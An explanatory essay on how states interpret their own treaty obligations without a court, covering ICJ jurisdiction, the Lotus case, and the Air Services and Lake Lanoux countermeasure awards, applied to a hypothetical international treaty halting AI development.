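# Auto-interpretation: how states judge their own treaty obligations, and what that means for agreements to halt AI development

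## Who decides what a treaty requires when there is no judge?

Auto-interpretation is a state's own reading of its legal obligations, and of the facts that trigger them, without a judge or an agreed body to check it. This is normal in international law. A homeowner in a contract dispute with a builder can sue, and the builder has to appear or risk losing. Governments mostly cannot sue each other this way, because no court has general power over states that have not accepted its jurisdiction. When two governments disagree about what their treaty requires, each usually acts on its own reading.

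A treaty to restrain artificial intelligence could face this problem early. It might take the form of a halt condition, a commitment to stop or suspend AI development once a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. If the treaty does not say who decides whether the trigger has occurred, each government decides for itself.

### Why international courts need consent

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the United Nations' highest court for disputes between states. Its rulings bind the parties and cannot be appealed. But the Court can decide cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and *The Court at a Glance* (ICJ, 2023) lists three ways to do so. Two states can sign a special agreement that sends the Court one particular dispute. They can belong to a treaty with a clause that lets either of them take disagreements about that treaty to the Court; over 300 treaties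 have one. Or each can file a general declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, accepting jurisdiction in advance for disputes with any other state that has done the same. Lawyers call this last arrangement compulsory jurisdiction, although states choose whether to accept it.

Iceland filed such a declaration on 26 February 2026, bringing the number of states that have one to 75 (Karsu 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). A case on this basis needs a declaration from each side, so 75 declarations cover only about 15 percent of the possible pairs among the UN's 193 members.

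Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom is among the 75 states that accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United Nations register, *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, lists France and the United States in brackets, which mark declarations that have ended, and has no entry for China or Russia. The United States gave notice that it was ending its declaration in October 1985, during a case that Nicaragua had brought against it. The United Kingdom's legal adviser, Langrish, still described the country as a "steadfast supporter" of the Court in an October 2025 statement to the General Assembly, *United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court of Justice*.

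Even Britain, which accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, limits it in disputes over nuclear disarmament. According to Inside Story, an Australian magazine, Britain's current declaration lets the Court rule on such disputes only if all five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are in the case. The other four, which are also permanent members of the Security Council, do not accept compulsory jurisdiction, so any one of them can block a case by declining to take part. The minister who announced the change to the declaration told the House of Commons that Britain's actions could not "meaningfully be judged in isolation". A government that hosts leading AI companies could plausibly make the same argument about a halt.

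Other declarations also let states avoid being sued. Canada rewrote its declaration in August 2023, and a state that wants to sue must now give it six months' written notice. Canada also keeps the right to amend or withdraw its acceptance, effective as soon as it notifies the UN, so it has six months to leave before a case can start. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, calls the rewrite an effective withdrawal.

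Without the other state's consent, the Court does not act on a case. On 1 September 2026 the Pacific state of Vanuatu asked the Court to settle its dispute with France over two uninhabited islands. According to Reuters' *Vanuatu tries to take island dispute with France to UN's top court*, the Court sent the claim to Paris and announced that it would take no action "unless and until France consents". Awsaf (2026) notes in *Islands Held in Trust* that Vanuatu has no declaration either. It therefore relied on a procedural rule that allows a state to file first and ask for consent afterwards. Mali used the same rule in September 2025 for a claim that Algerian forces had destroyed one of its drones (NUS Centre for International Law, *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin*, 2025). Unless the other government agrees, each side in such a dispute keeps its own view of who is right.

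Consent makes a large difference. Myanmar has never been among the declaring states, but in November 2026 the Court ruled that it had committed genocide against the Rohingya. The Court could hear the case because the 1948 Genocide Convention is one of the treaties with a clause that sends disputes to the ICJ. Such a ruling is a third-party determination, meaning a finding on law or fact by a court, arbitral tribunal or organ that the parties have accepted.

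Such findings may not end the argument, though, and they take time. AP's *Myanmar is the first state found responsible for genocide* reports a vote of nine judges to six. In South Africa's case against Israel, which began in 2023, Israel has until May 2029 to file its written arguments. The Court can order interim measures within weeks, as it did against Russia in March 2022, but it has few means of enforcement, and states sometimes ignore it (*What is the International Court of Justice?*, 2026). Governments still act on their own readings in the years before a final ruling, and sometimes after it.

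In *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2007) examined a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She found that only about half had any dispute resolution provision. Such a provision may require only negotiation, which leaves each side with its own reading of the treaty if the talks fail. The share of treaties that put a judge over the parties is therefore smaller than half.

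Koremenos looks for the explanation in the kind of cooperation problem the parties face. She also notes that someone who thinks power decides everything will wonder why half of all treaties include dispute provisions, while someone who believes in an international legal order will wonder why the other half don't. On either view, a halt treaty without them would be unremarkable.

### All the parties, a third party, or each state alone

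The parties to a treaty can agree on what it means, accept a third party's interpretation, or each interpret it for themselves. *Art and Auto-Interpretation of Treaties*, a post by the international lawyer Duncan Hollis on Opinio Juris, takes these three options from the jurist Leo Gross, who in his theory of auto-interpretation asked who has the authority to interpret before asking by what rules. Hollis thinks that in most cases states have agreed on neither a common reading nor a third party, and that the likely result is competing readings with no way to resolve them.

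When all the parties to a treaty agree on what it means, their shared reading is called an authentic interpretation. Berner (2016), in *Authentic Interpretation in Public International Law*, says that such an interpretation comes from whoever made the rule and has the same legal value as the rule. States that can amend or end their treaty can also settle its meaning, and Berner concludes that when they do so they are in effect making law. A court has less authority because it interprets with power delegated by the parties, and others can still ask whether it got the parties' intention right.

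Lawyers have lately become less sure that a joint reading always binds. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, concluded in 2018 that agreements of this kind "are not necessarily legally binding". Zarbiyev (2023), in *A Quiet Revolution in the Making?*, sees this as a real shift and shows that the older view never had much formal support. The precedent lawyers usually cite for that view, a 1923 advisory opinion in a border dispute between Poland and Czechoslovakia, concerned a conference of governments explaining its own earlier decision, not a treaty.

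This doctrinal doubt is probably a minor worry for a halt agreement. The bigger obstacle is that an authentic interpretation requires the agreement of every party, including the one whose conduct is in question. A government whose rivals say it must stop training AI systems can block a joint interpretation by refusing to agree.

A third party avoids that veto if the parties accepted it beforehand, but its authority is still limited. Hollis gives the example of the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, under which foreigners in custody have a right to be told that they may contact their consulate. The ICJ ruled on what remedy the United States owed to certain Mexican prisoners who had not been told. The United States apparently accepted the ruling for the prisoners it named. For other prisoners, the US Supreme Court thought the ICJ had misread the treaty and gave its own interpretation.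 Hollis suggests that which court was right depends largely on whom one asks.

Without a judge, each state interprets the treaty for itself. This auto-interpretation needs no permission in the treaty's text, so it differs from a self-judging clause, which expressly refers to a state's own judgment with words such as "which it considers necessary". Every party may interpret the treaty for itself, and no party's reading binds the others.

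### What the Vienna Convention regulates

International law has rules for interpreting treaties, set out in Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969 and which came into force in 1980. Lawyers generally treat these articles as customary law, which binds states through general practice even if they never joined the convention.

Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also takes into account later agreements between the parties about the meaning, their practice in applying the treaty if it shows a shared understanding, and other relevant rules of international law. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one. Article 32 lets the interpreter use supplementary material, chiefly the drafting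 history, to confirm a meaning, or to determine one when the Article 31 method leaves the text ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. When a treaty has authentic versions in several languages, Article 33 normally gives them equal authority, and where they differ the interpreter looks for the meaning that best reconciles them.

These rules govern how to interpret a treaty, but they leave plenty of room for honest disagreement, partly because Article 31 does not rank its elements. One government can rely on a word's ordinary meaning and another on the treaty's purpose, and both can claim to be following the method. Hollis observes that lawyers find the drafting history useful when it favours them and "subsidiary" when it does not.

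The three articles do not cover whose interpretation prevails, and according to Zarbiyev, no formal legal text specifies how much weight any particular interpretation carries. Attempts to claim such weight have met resistance. In 2008 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a major human rights treaty, circulated a draft that described its views in individual cases as legally binding. The United States called this an "extraordinary assertion of authority", several other governments also objected, and the Committee removed the claim.

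The rules of interpretation still do some good, because a government has to defend its reading in terms that other governments recognize, and a reading with no basis in the text looks bad. But two governments can apply the rules correctly and reach different answers, and the rules can't resolve that disagreement.

### Words, facts and responses

A government must make at least two judgements before it can say that another state has broken a treaty. It must interpret the text to know what the treaty requires, and establish the facts to know what the other state did. It usually then has to choose a response.

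Article 36(2) of the ICJ's Statute lists disputes about interpretation separately from disputes about facts, and several states repeat its list in their declarations. Bulgaria's covers disputes about the interpretation of a treaty, any question of international law, the existence of a fact that would amount to a breach, and the nature or extent of the reparation. The genocide case between Croatia and Serbia shows why the separation matters. In 2015 the Court found that acts of the kind the Genocide Convention covers had taken place, but it did not find the intent to destroy a group that the definition requires. Two governments could agree on that definition and still disagree about whether the evidence met it.

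Interpreting a treaty, finding the facts and choosing a response also need different remedies. Careful drafting can narrow a dispute about wording, but it cannot get an inspector into a data centre. Parties could let a technical agency find the facts while they interpret the treaty themselves, or they could delegate interpretation and keep fact-finding. The Vienna rules help only with interpretation and contain no procedure for gathering evidence. A court can order reparation, but a state without a court has to decide for itself whether to protest, suspend its own performance or retaliate. The best-known authority for this freedom is the Air Services award of 1978. A government that has misread the treaty may therefore punish lawful conduct.

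### An invented halt clause

An example makes this concrete. The following clause is invented and comes from no real treaty:

> Each Party shall suspend training when any system on its territory completes, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours.

Each party would have to decide what the clause's terms mean, even though it contains two numbers. "Training" could cover only the large initial run that produces a model or also the later rounds that refine it, and it could refer to the system in question alone or to every developer in the country. "System" could mean a bare model or a model with tools and many copies working together. A model may or may not be "on its territory" if its developer is in one country and its servers are in another. "Completes" could mean passing an automatic test or producing work that an employer would accept. "Half the time" could be an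 average over a whole set of tasks, including easy ones, or a rate that the system must reach on each task. The "skilled person" might already know the software or be seeing it for the first time, and "24 hours" might mean three working days or one day and night. Each party would also need to know which systems exist on its territory, including those that companies have not released, how each performs on suitable tasks, and how long people take to do the same tasks. Once the duty applied, it would need to know whether training had stopped. It would have to judge all of this for its own companies, and then for everyone else's from whatever it could see.

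Suppose that the United States and China signed a treaty with this clause and no provision for settling disputes. Neither country has a declaration in force accepting the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, so neither could sue the other there without its consent. If American officials concluded that a Chinese system had passed the mark and Chinese officials disagreed, training in China would stop only if Beijing changed its mind.

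## Is a state free to do whatever no rule forbids?

A government in Beijing's position could also argue that its developers may carry on if the treaty does not cover what they are doing and no other rule of international law forbids it. This argument relies on what lawyers call the Lotus principle, that a state may do whatever international law does not forbid. The principle is named after a French steamer whose collision with a Turkish ship led to a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the ICJ. Many law teachers present it as the ground rule of international law, though some scholars doubt that the judges ever laid it down.

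### The collision and the question

Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus ran into the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas off Lesbos. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. The Lotus saved ten people and reached Constantinople the next day. On 5 August the Turkish authorities asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, to come ashore and give evidence. They then arrested him and Hassan Bey, the collier's captain, on a charge of manslaughter. In September a Turkish court sentenced Demons to 80 days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds, and gave Hassan Bey a slightly heavier penalty.

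France protested at once and argued that only its own courts could try a French officer for his conduct on a French ship. On 2 September Turkey said it had no objection to sending the dispute to The Hague, and France agreed four days later.

Article 15 of a convention signed at Lausanne in 1923 provided that questions of jurisdiction between Turkey and the other parties, including France, should follow "the principles of international law", but it did not list any. The two governments therefore asked the Court whether Turkey had acted in conflict with those principles and, if so, which ones. France argued that Turkey could bring the prosecution only if a rule permitted it, while Turkey argued that it could do so unless a rule forbade it.

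### Freedom at home and a bar abroad

The Court preferred Turkey's approach, partly because the two governments had asked which principles Turkey had violated, not which ones authorized it to act. More generally, the Court reasoned that international law governs independent states, and that the rules binding them come from their own will, as expressed in treaties or generally accepted practice. It concluded that "[r]estrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed", which means that whoever claims a restriction exists has to show that it does.

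The next paragraph of the judgment, which people quote less often, starts from the opposite presumption, that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule permits it. The Court applied the same bar to foreign ships at sea. If a Turkish warship had been at the scene and sent an officer aboard the Lotus to take evidence, Turkey would have broken the law. But Turkey had tried Demons in Turkey, and the Court held that states have wide discretion to apply their own law, at home, to events elsewhere.

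The Court then looked for a rule against this particular prosecution. France pointed out that states hardly ever prosecuted foreign officers after collisions. The judges replied that this showed only that states had often held back. Holding back creates a customary rule only when states do it because they believe they have a duty to. By the same reasoning, a government that kept its AI developers from starting large training runs for a year out of caution would not help create a rule against such runs.

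The judges also noted that France and Germany had apparently not protested when Italian and Belgian courts tried collision cases involving their ships. Demons's alleged negligence had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the Court treated like Turkish territory for this purpose. Turkey could therefore prosecute him, as could France.

According to the Court's *The Case of the S.S. "Lotus"*, twelve judges sat, including a Turkish national judge, Feïzi-Daïm Bey. They divided six to six, and President Max Huber's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. Feïzi-Daïm Bey sided with Turkey and the French judge, Weiss, with France. Moore, one of the six dissenters, agreed with the majority that after a collision the ship's home state had no exclusive right to prosecute, so the judges were seven to five on that point. In *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*, he objected only to the prosecution's link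 with an article of the Turkish penal code that covered crimes committed abroad against Turks.

### Who looks for the rule

Under the Lotus principle, a state is free to do whatever no rule forbids, but someone must first decide whether such a rule exists. In the 1927 Lotus case, a court examined treaties, national judgments and scholarly writings before it concluded that Turkey was free to prosecute. A government with no court above it decides for itself whether a rule exists, which is auto-interpretation.

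Reversing the principle would not change that. Suppose France had won, and every state needed a permissive rule before it could act. In the next dispute without a judge, the acting state would decide for itself whether it had such a rule. Turkey had several possible rules to cite, including one that treated its ship as Turkish territory and one that allowed the two officers to be tried together. Conversely, if states kept the Lotus principle but gave a court power over all of them, no state's reading would be final.

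When there is no court, a government can combine the two by reading a doubtful treaty narrowly and then treating everything outside that reading as its freedom. Under the invented halt clause, it might decide that "training" means only the large initial run. It could then say that it was free to continue the later rounds that refine a model, because nothing else forbids them. That conclusion follows if the narrow reading is right, but nobody except the government has checked the reading. A rival that thinks "training" includes refinement would say that the treaty already forbids the work, so it would have no need to ask whether another rule does.

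### Did the judges mean it?

Loder, a former president of the Court, summed up Turkey's case as "every door is open unless it is closed by treaty or by established Custom". He thought this was contrary to the spirit of international law, and that the independence of states meant one state's criminal law could not reach what a foreigner did outside its territory unless states had accepted an exception. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Weiss* held that international law has only one source, the agreement of all nations, and that Turkey was stretching sovereignty far beyond its proper limits. Lord Finlay objected to the way the majority read the question. In his view, the governments had asked whether international law authorized the trial, so France did not need to produce a rule against it.

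The dissenters believed in sovereignty and consent as firmly as the majority did. Turkey's independence included trying people in its own courts, and France's included not having its officers tried abroad for what they did on French ships. It isn't clear how a judge could use a presumption in favour of independence to decide which of the two to protect.

Another objection is that the Court did not need the presumption to decide the case. It wrote that France's approach would have led to the same result, since France would first have had to prove that a general ban on such prosecutions existed. If that is right, the presumption was an aside, which carries less authority than the reasons a decision depends on.

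Wani's re-examination of the judgment, *常設国際司法裁判所Lotus号事件判決の再検討（1）* (University of Osaka, 2026), does not accept the Court's statement here. It argues that Turkey would have lost if the law had started from a ban, because other states had generally not prosecuted in such cases and Turkey could not have shown a practice that permitted its trial. This seems correct, and it means that the choice of starting point did matter. But the judges needed a starting point only for the use of a state's own courts for acts committed elsewhere, not for the whole of international law.

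Wani also points to a passage that people often omit when quoting the judgment. The Court accepted that international law could have banned such jurisdiction in general and allowed it in particular cases, and found only that the law of the time did not. So the default can vary by field. States may not use force unless an exception such as self-defence applies, but they may use a type of weapon in war unless a specific ban or a general principle, such as the one against unnecessary suffering, rules it out. Wani leaves his full reassessment of the judgment to a later instalment.

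Frontier AI has no settled default of this kind. A government that wanted to continue training would presumably compare its models to weapons, because it could then ask its critics to identify a rule that forbids the training.

Two earlier critics go further. Hugh Handeyside, in volume 29 of the Michigan Journal of International Law, argued that even narrow versions of the principle are problematic now that international law covers so much more. He thought the ICJ had treated the principle as irrelevant at best and wrong at worst. An Hertogen's *Letting Lotus Bloom* (2015) defends the judgment but argues that the principle is a misreading of it. The majority described rules that let independent communities coexist and pursue common aims, and she says that merely leaving states free to act serves neither purpose. Her objection has some force for AI, because one country's freedom to train a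 system may put others at risk.

Serdy (2026) separates the broad principle from the narrow rule that both ships' home states may prosecute after a collision. One can accept that France deserved to lose without believing that states may do whatever no rule forbids. States later reversed the collision rule by treaties in 1952, 1958 and 1982, so today only France could try an officer like Demons. The judgment's wider reasoning has lasted better. *Might Contain Traces of Lotus* (2023) describes how two international tribunals endorsed the judgment in 2019 and 2020, after about a century of relative neglect by the ICJ.

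Serdy adds, from his own time as an official, that "98% of the time" governments consider themselves bound only by what they have accepted, and that the exceptions come when they are suing someone. The figure is his impression rather than a count, but it suggests that governments will keep using the principle whatever scholars decide.

### What the later Court made of silence

The ICJ came closest to the Lotus principle in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had supported rebels against the Nicaraguan government, and it argued, among other things, that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved aggressive intent. The Court declined to assess the build-up. It held in paragraph 269 that the only rules that limit the level of a sovereign state's armaments are those the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise", and that this is true for every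 state.

The Court did not cite Lotus in that paragraph, but its reasoning is much the same and is hard to reconcile with the view that the Lotus principle is obsolete. A government outside a halt treaty could argue that if international law sets no limit on a state's missiles until the state accepts one, it probably sets none on the size of its training runs either. The passage covers only how much weaponry a state may possess, though, and the same judgment found that the United States had broken the law by using force.

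In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Some governments objected that states need no permission. In its 1996 opinion, the Court thought this objection made little difference, because the nuclear states before it accepted, or at least did not dispute, that humanitarian law restricted what they could do. It found that international law neither specifically authorizes nuclear weapons nor comprehensively bans them. It also noted that, in state practice, particular weapons are illegal because a rule prohibits them, not because no rule authorizes them.

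The judges then divided seven to seven on the main point, and President Bedjaoui's casting vote decided it. The Court held that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say whether their use would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. On a strict reading of Lotus, a state is free to act if the Court can find no ban. Judge Guillaume drew that conclusion in his separate opinion. Bedjaoui rejected it in a declaration and warned against treating the Court's uncertainty as permission. The Court itself did not choose between the two views.

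In October 2008 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was "in accordance with international law". The Court took this to mean only whether a rule prohibited the declaration. It found no such rule and concluded in 2010, by ten votes to four, that the declaration had not violated international law. It added that an act that does not violate international law is not necessarily the exercise of a right.

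Judge Simma voted with the majority, but his declaration criticized the Court for taking an "old, tired view of international law", which he traced to the Lotus case. He thought the Court should have considered whether the law might be deliberately neutral on some acts, or merely tolerate them, instead of treating everything that no rule forbids as equally lawful.

His complaint points to the difference between what Kolb (2025) discusses as strong and weak permissions. A strong permission is a right to act granted by a rule, while a weak permission is only the absence of a rule against the act. Serdy warns against treating a weak permission as a strong one, because a state can breach another obligation by doing something nobody has forbidden. Even if no treaty limited AI training, a government would still have its general duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights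 of other states.

### After a state has signed

The Lotus judges based their presumption on consent, and a state that joins a treaty has consented to its terms. The Permanent Court had already considered whether a state could use its sovereignty to narrow a treaty obligation in its first judgment, in 1923. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the Kiel Canal open to ships of all nations at peace with it. In 1921 Germany turned away the steamship Wimbledon, which was carrying munitions to Poland, and argued that a neutral state must be free to refuse such cargo. Germany asked the Court to read the treaty narrowly because it limited German sovereignty. The Court refused to do so where a narrow reading "would destroy what has been clearly granted". It also held that making binding agreements is an exercise of sovereignty.

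The ICJ confirmed the point in 2009, in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over an 1858 treaty on navigation of the San Juan River. It agreed that limits on sovereignty should not be presumed, but held that this does not mean a treaty's limits should be read narrowly from the outset. A party to a halt treaty therefore cannot justify the narrowest reading of "training" by its sovereignty alone. It has to use the ordinary rules of interpretation. A court was able to correct Germany, however, because the Treaty of Versailles provided for one.

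The presumption still protects states that never joined the treaty, and it still covers whatever the treaty leaves out. The parties can leave out less by banning all training above a certain scale except the kinds they list. Using a new technique above that scale would then be unlawful until the parties added it to the list, whereas under a treaty that listed banned techniques, it would be lawful until they banned it.

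None of this helps with a dispute about facts. If two governments agree that their treaty forbids further training once a system passes a threshold, and disagree only about whether a system has passed it, the law has no gap for the Lotus principle to fill. A government that says it is free to continue because it is unsure is making a claim about its evidence, and the other government may have different evidence or none.

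## May a state act on its own view that another state has broken a treaty?

A government that believes a rival has broken their treaty can, without waiting for a judge to agree, withhold something it owes the rival until the rival complies. Lawyers call this a countermeasure, a non-forcible act that would be unlawful if it were not a response to another state's earlier breach. The Air Services award of 1978, which arose from a dispute about passengers changing planes in London, supports this freedom to respond. The government decides for itself whether there was a breach, but if it is wrong, its own response breaks the law.

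### Pan Am's flights to Paris

France and the United States signed an agreement on air services in 1946, and in 1960 they added a right for American airlines to fly from the US West Coast to Paris via London. According to the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), the official report of the award, Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) used the route on and off until March 1975. On 20 February 1978, Pan Am told the French aviation authority that it would resume the service on 1 May with six flights a week each way. Passengers would fly to London in a Boeing 747 and continue to Paris in a smaller Boeing 727, a switch the industry calls a change of gauge.

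The 1946 agreement regulated changes of gauge in France and the United States but did not mention changes in third countries. France argued that it controlled its own airspace, so whatever the agreement did not grant was forbidden. The United States argued that the limits applied only where the agreement stated them. The disagreement was partly the one in the Lotus case, over whether a state must show a rule permitting its conduct or the objecting state must show a rule forbidding it. On 14 March the French authority refused Pan Am's plan.

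Pan Am flew anyway. On 1 and 2 May the French police only wrote reports, but on 3 May they surrounded the 727 at Orly airport and told the captain to return to London with his passengers and freight still on board. Pan Am then suspended the flights.

The next day the United States proposed binding arbitration, provided that Pan Am could keep flying in the meantime. On 9 May, before France had replied, the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered the French airlines Air France and UTA to file their schedules for flights to and from the United States. France accepted arbitration in principle on 13 May but protested against the order. On 31 May the Board issued a second order. It would have stopped Air France's three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris via Montreal from 12 July, for as long as France kept Pan Am off its route.

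The second order never took effect, because on 11 July, one day before the deadline, the two governments signed an agreement to arbitrate. The Board had to cancel its orders, and Pan Am could make 95 flights each way between London and Paris while the case went on. Three arbitrators would give a binding decision on whether Pan Am could change aircraft in London and an advisory opinion on whether the United States had the right to act against the French airlines.

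The arbitrators gave their award on 9 December 1978. They decided by two votes to one that Pan Am could change aircraft in London, provided the service was continuous. They also decided unanimously that the United States had the right to act as it did. This second answer was advisory, and it contains the passage that lawyers quote on countermeasures.

### Paragraph 81 and its exception

Under paragraph 81 of the award, "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States", unless special obligations under particular treaties, notably through the machinery of international organizations, lead to a different result. A state that believes another has violated an obligation may therefore affirm its rights through countermeasures, within the limits that general international law sets on armed force.

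A casebook version of the Arbitral Tribunal's *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978) replaces the first sentence of the paragraph with an ellipsis, so a student who reads only that version sees the right to respond but not the exception. That exception would let the drafters of a halt treaty change the default by agreeing that no party may respond to a suspected breach until a named body has confirmed it. Members of the World Trade Organization have accepted something close to this, since they need the organization's authorization before they suspend trade concessions.

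### How far the United States could go

France had argued that even if it was in the wrong, the American response was unlawful. According to the summary of the pleadings in *Air Services Agreement of 27 March 1946 case (United States/France)* (1978), France said that a state may retaliate only when it has no other legal way to settle a dispute, and the 1946 agreement provided for arbitration. France also complained that the United States had made no formal demand first. It considered the response excessive because the second order would have stopped flights that nobody disputed and cost Air France far more than Pan Am had lost.

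The United States replied that the two services were roughly equivalent. It also argued that a state in France's position would have no incentive to move quickly unless a tribunal was already in place and could order interim measures at once.

On proportionality, the arbitrators largely sided with the United States. They accepted that a countermeasure must have some equivalence to the alleged breach, but said that one can judge this only approximately. They thought they had to weigh the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, because the United States had similar air agreements with many other countries and the French position threatened its general policy. The American measures did not seem "clearly disproportionate" to them, though they admitted that neither side had given them enough evidence to be sure. One arbitrator, Paul Reuter, accepted the result but wrote that one could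 still have "serious doubts" about the proportionality of the measures.

This measure favors the state that retaliates, since a government can usually find a principle at issue in even a small injury. In a dispute over an AI halt, both governments would probably say that their national security was at stake, and a test that gives weight to such claims would do little to restrain them.

The arbitrators worried about escalation, which they saw in the sequence from Pan Am's landings to the police at Orly to the American orders. They also noted that nobody could be certain whether the United States wanted reciprocity, a faster settlement, or an example to other countries, and that France could have understood the measures differently from how the United States meant them. A state that takes countermeasures, they wrote, should be betting on the other side's wisdom and not on its weakness. They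 still declined to ban countermeasures during negotiations, especially when the state taking them offers a quicker way to settle the dispute.

France said that the United States had deliberately kept the orders in place to make it accept binding arbitration, although the 1946 agreement provided only for an advisory opinion. The United States denied any undue pressure and said that France had also thought binding arbitration was the best method. The two governments signed the arbitration agreement the day before the flights were due to stop.

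### When a tribunal takes over

The arbitrators found that a state that has agreed in principle to arbitrate may still take countermeasures until the tribunal exists, if it does everything it can to speed up the arbitration. They thought that the United States had done this. They allowed countermeasures in this period because setting up a tribunal takes time and may need the other side's cooperation. Many lawyers thought that a state must not use countermeasures once a dispute is before a tribunal, and the arbitrators had some sympathy with this view but found it too simple.

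Once a tribunal can act, it can order interim measures to protect each side during the case. States then lose the right to start new countermeasures, to the extent that the tribunal can achieve the same purpose. The tribunal may also end existing countermeasures. The arbitrators called part of this result regrettable, but they thought it might make states more willing to accept arbitration, since they would not be defenceless while they waited.

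The International Law Commission (2001) later built on this reasoning in its articles on state responsibility and their commentary. Under Article 52, a state must suspend its countermeasures once the other state has stopped the wrongful act and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides. So a pending case does not by itself protect a state that is still in breach. The Security Council does not count as a court or tribunal, and an arbitral tribunal counts only once its members have been appointed. A halt treaty that merely promised arbitration would therefore leave its parties free to retaliate for the weeks or months it took to appoint the arbitrators, which is a long time in AI development.

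### What if the government is wrong?

If the arbitrators had agreed with France about the change of gauge, the United States might still have argued that its orders were lawful because it had honestly believed that France was in breach. Paragraph 81 gives this argument some support, because its test is what counts as a violation "in one State's view". Paragraph 74 seems to support it more strongly, because the arbitrators said there that they had to judge the American action "regardless of the answer to the question of substance", meaning whether France had broken the agreement.

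The International Law Commission rejected the argument. In its commentary to Article 49, it wrote that a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so "at its own risk", and may itself be responsible for a wrongful act if the assessment is incorrect. In footnote 12 of the July 2001 draft, the Commission said that paragraph 81 of the award does not mean the United States would have been justified whether or not France was in breach. According to the Commission, the arbitrators went on to hold that the United States was responding to an actual breach, and they never decided that an unjustified belief would have been enough.

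The Commission was right that the arbitrators never decided this, but its claim that they found an actual breach goes slightly further than the award. When dealing with the first question, they said that nobody had asked them to state whether any fact amounted to a breach, and they later referred to a violation "allegedly committed". Still, they held that Pan Am had the right France had refused it, and a French breach follows readily from that.

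The remark in paragraph 74 is also narrower than it first looks. In the next sentence the arbitrators asked whether the American action would have been unlawful even if France had violated the agreement first. That assumption favoured the United States, and the arbitrators did not address the harder case in which the United States had misread the agreement.

The International Court of Justice held in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, that a countermeasure must respond to a previous wrongful act of the state it targets. A state that mistakenly believes another has broken a treaty therefore cannot justify a countermeasure by showing that its mistake was honest.

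But someone has to establish that it was a mistake. Where no court has jurisdiction, the state that acted will keep saying it was right. The target will say it did nothing wrong, that the countermeasure is the first real breach, and that it may now take countermeasures itself. Both governments can follow the rules as they see them and still retaliate against each other. A state that acts "at its own risk" in that situation mostly risks the other side's response.

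### The accused state may carry on

The state accused of a breach may also rely on its own judgement. The leading authority is an arbitration about Lake Lanoux, on the French side of the Pyrenees. Water from the lake flows down the River Carol into Spain. France planned to dam the lake, raising its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and to divert the water towards another river, the Ariège, to generate electricity. A tunnel would return the same amount of water to the Carol upstream of the Spanish users. Spain argued that an 1866 treaty and its Additional Act barred France from beginning without Spanish consent.

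In *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), five arbitrators, including Paul Reuter, rejected the argument that France needed Spain's agreement before acting. They reasoned that such a duty would give Spain a veto over what France did on its own territory, and they would accept that restriction only on clear and convincing evidence. The treaty required France to give notice, which is a smaller duty than obtaining consent.

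In paragraph 16 the arbitrators say more generally that each state evaluates the facts and rules of a dispute for itself, "in a reasonable manner and in good faith", and that its evaluation may contradict another state's. A state does not have to stop what it is doing because another state objects, unless it has undertaken to stop. If it later turns out to have exceeded its rights, it bears the responsibility. The arbitrators thought that Spain's argument, taken to its limit, would either paralyse governments whenever they disagreed or force every dispute before a third party, and they found no support for either result in state practice.

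So Lake Lanoux applies to the accused government and Air Services to the accuser. Under the invented halt clause, Chinese officials could let training continue while the dispute lasted, provided they had reasonably and honestly concluded that no system had passed the mark. Refusing to look at test results would be hard to defend as a good-faith evaluation. If American officials wanted a pause during the dispute, the treaty would have to require one.

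Spain also worried that once France controlled the flow, it could cut off the water if it chose. Similar worries come up in debates about AI. The arbitrators replied that nobody may presume bad faith. They added that technology had given people many ways to break their promises, but that states did not need permission from those they might threaten before possessing such means. They knew of no general rule against a state putting itself in a position to injure a neighbour unlawfully. The International Court later took much the same view of armaments in the Nicaragua case.

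### The conditions for a lawful countermeasure

Suppose a halt treaty is in force and American officials believe China has failed to suspend training after a system passed the threshold. To act on that belief, they first need a breach that has already happened. In the Danube case, Hungary announced in May 1992 that it was ending its treaty with Czechoslovakia because Czechoslovakia was building works to divert the river. The diversion began only in October, and the Court held that Hungary had acted too early, since the building work was not yet a breach. By the same logic, a forecast that a Chinese system will pass the threshold next month would not justify a countermeasure today.

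Washington would then have to ask China to comply, notify it of the decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. It could do all three at once and act soon afterwards. The International Law Commission makes an exception for urgent measures that preserve a state's rights, such as a temporary freeze on assets that the other government might withdraw within hours. A government worried about a training run near completion might well rely on this exception, though the Commission had in mind measures that keep things as they are.

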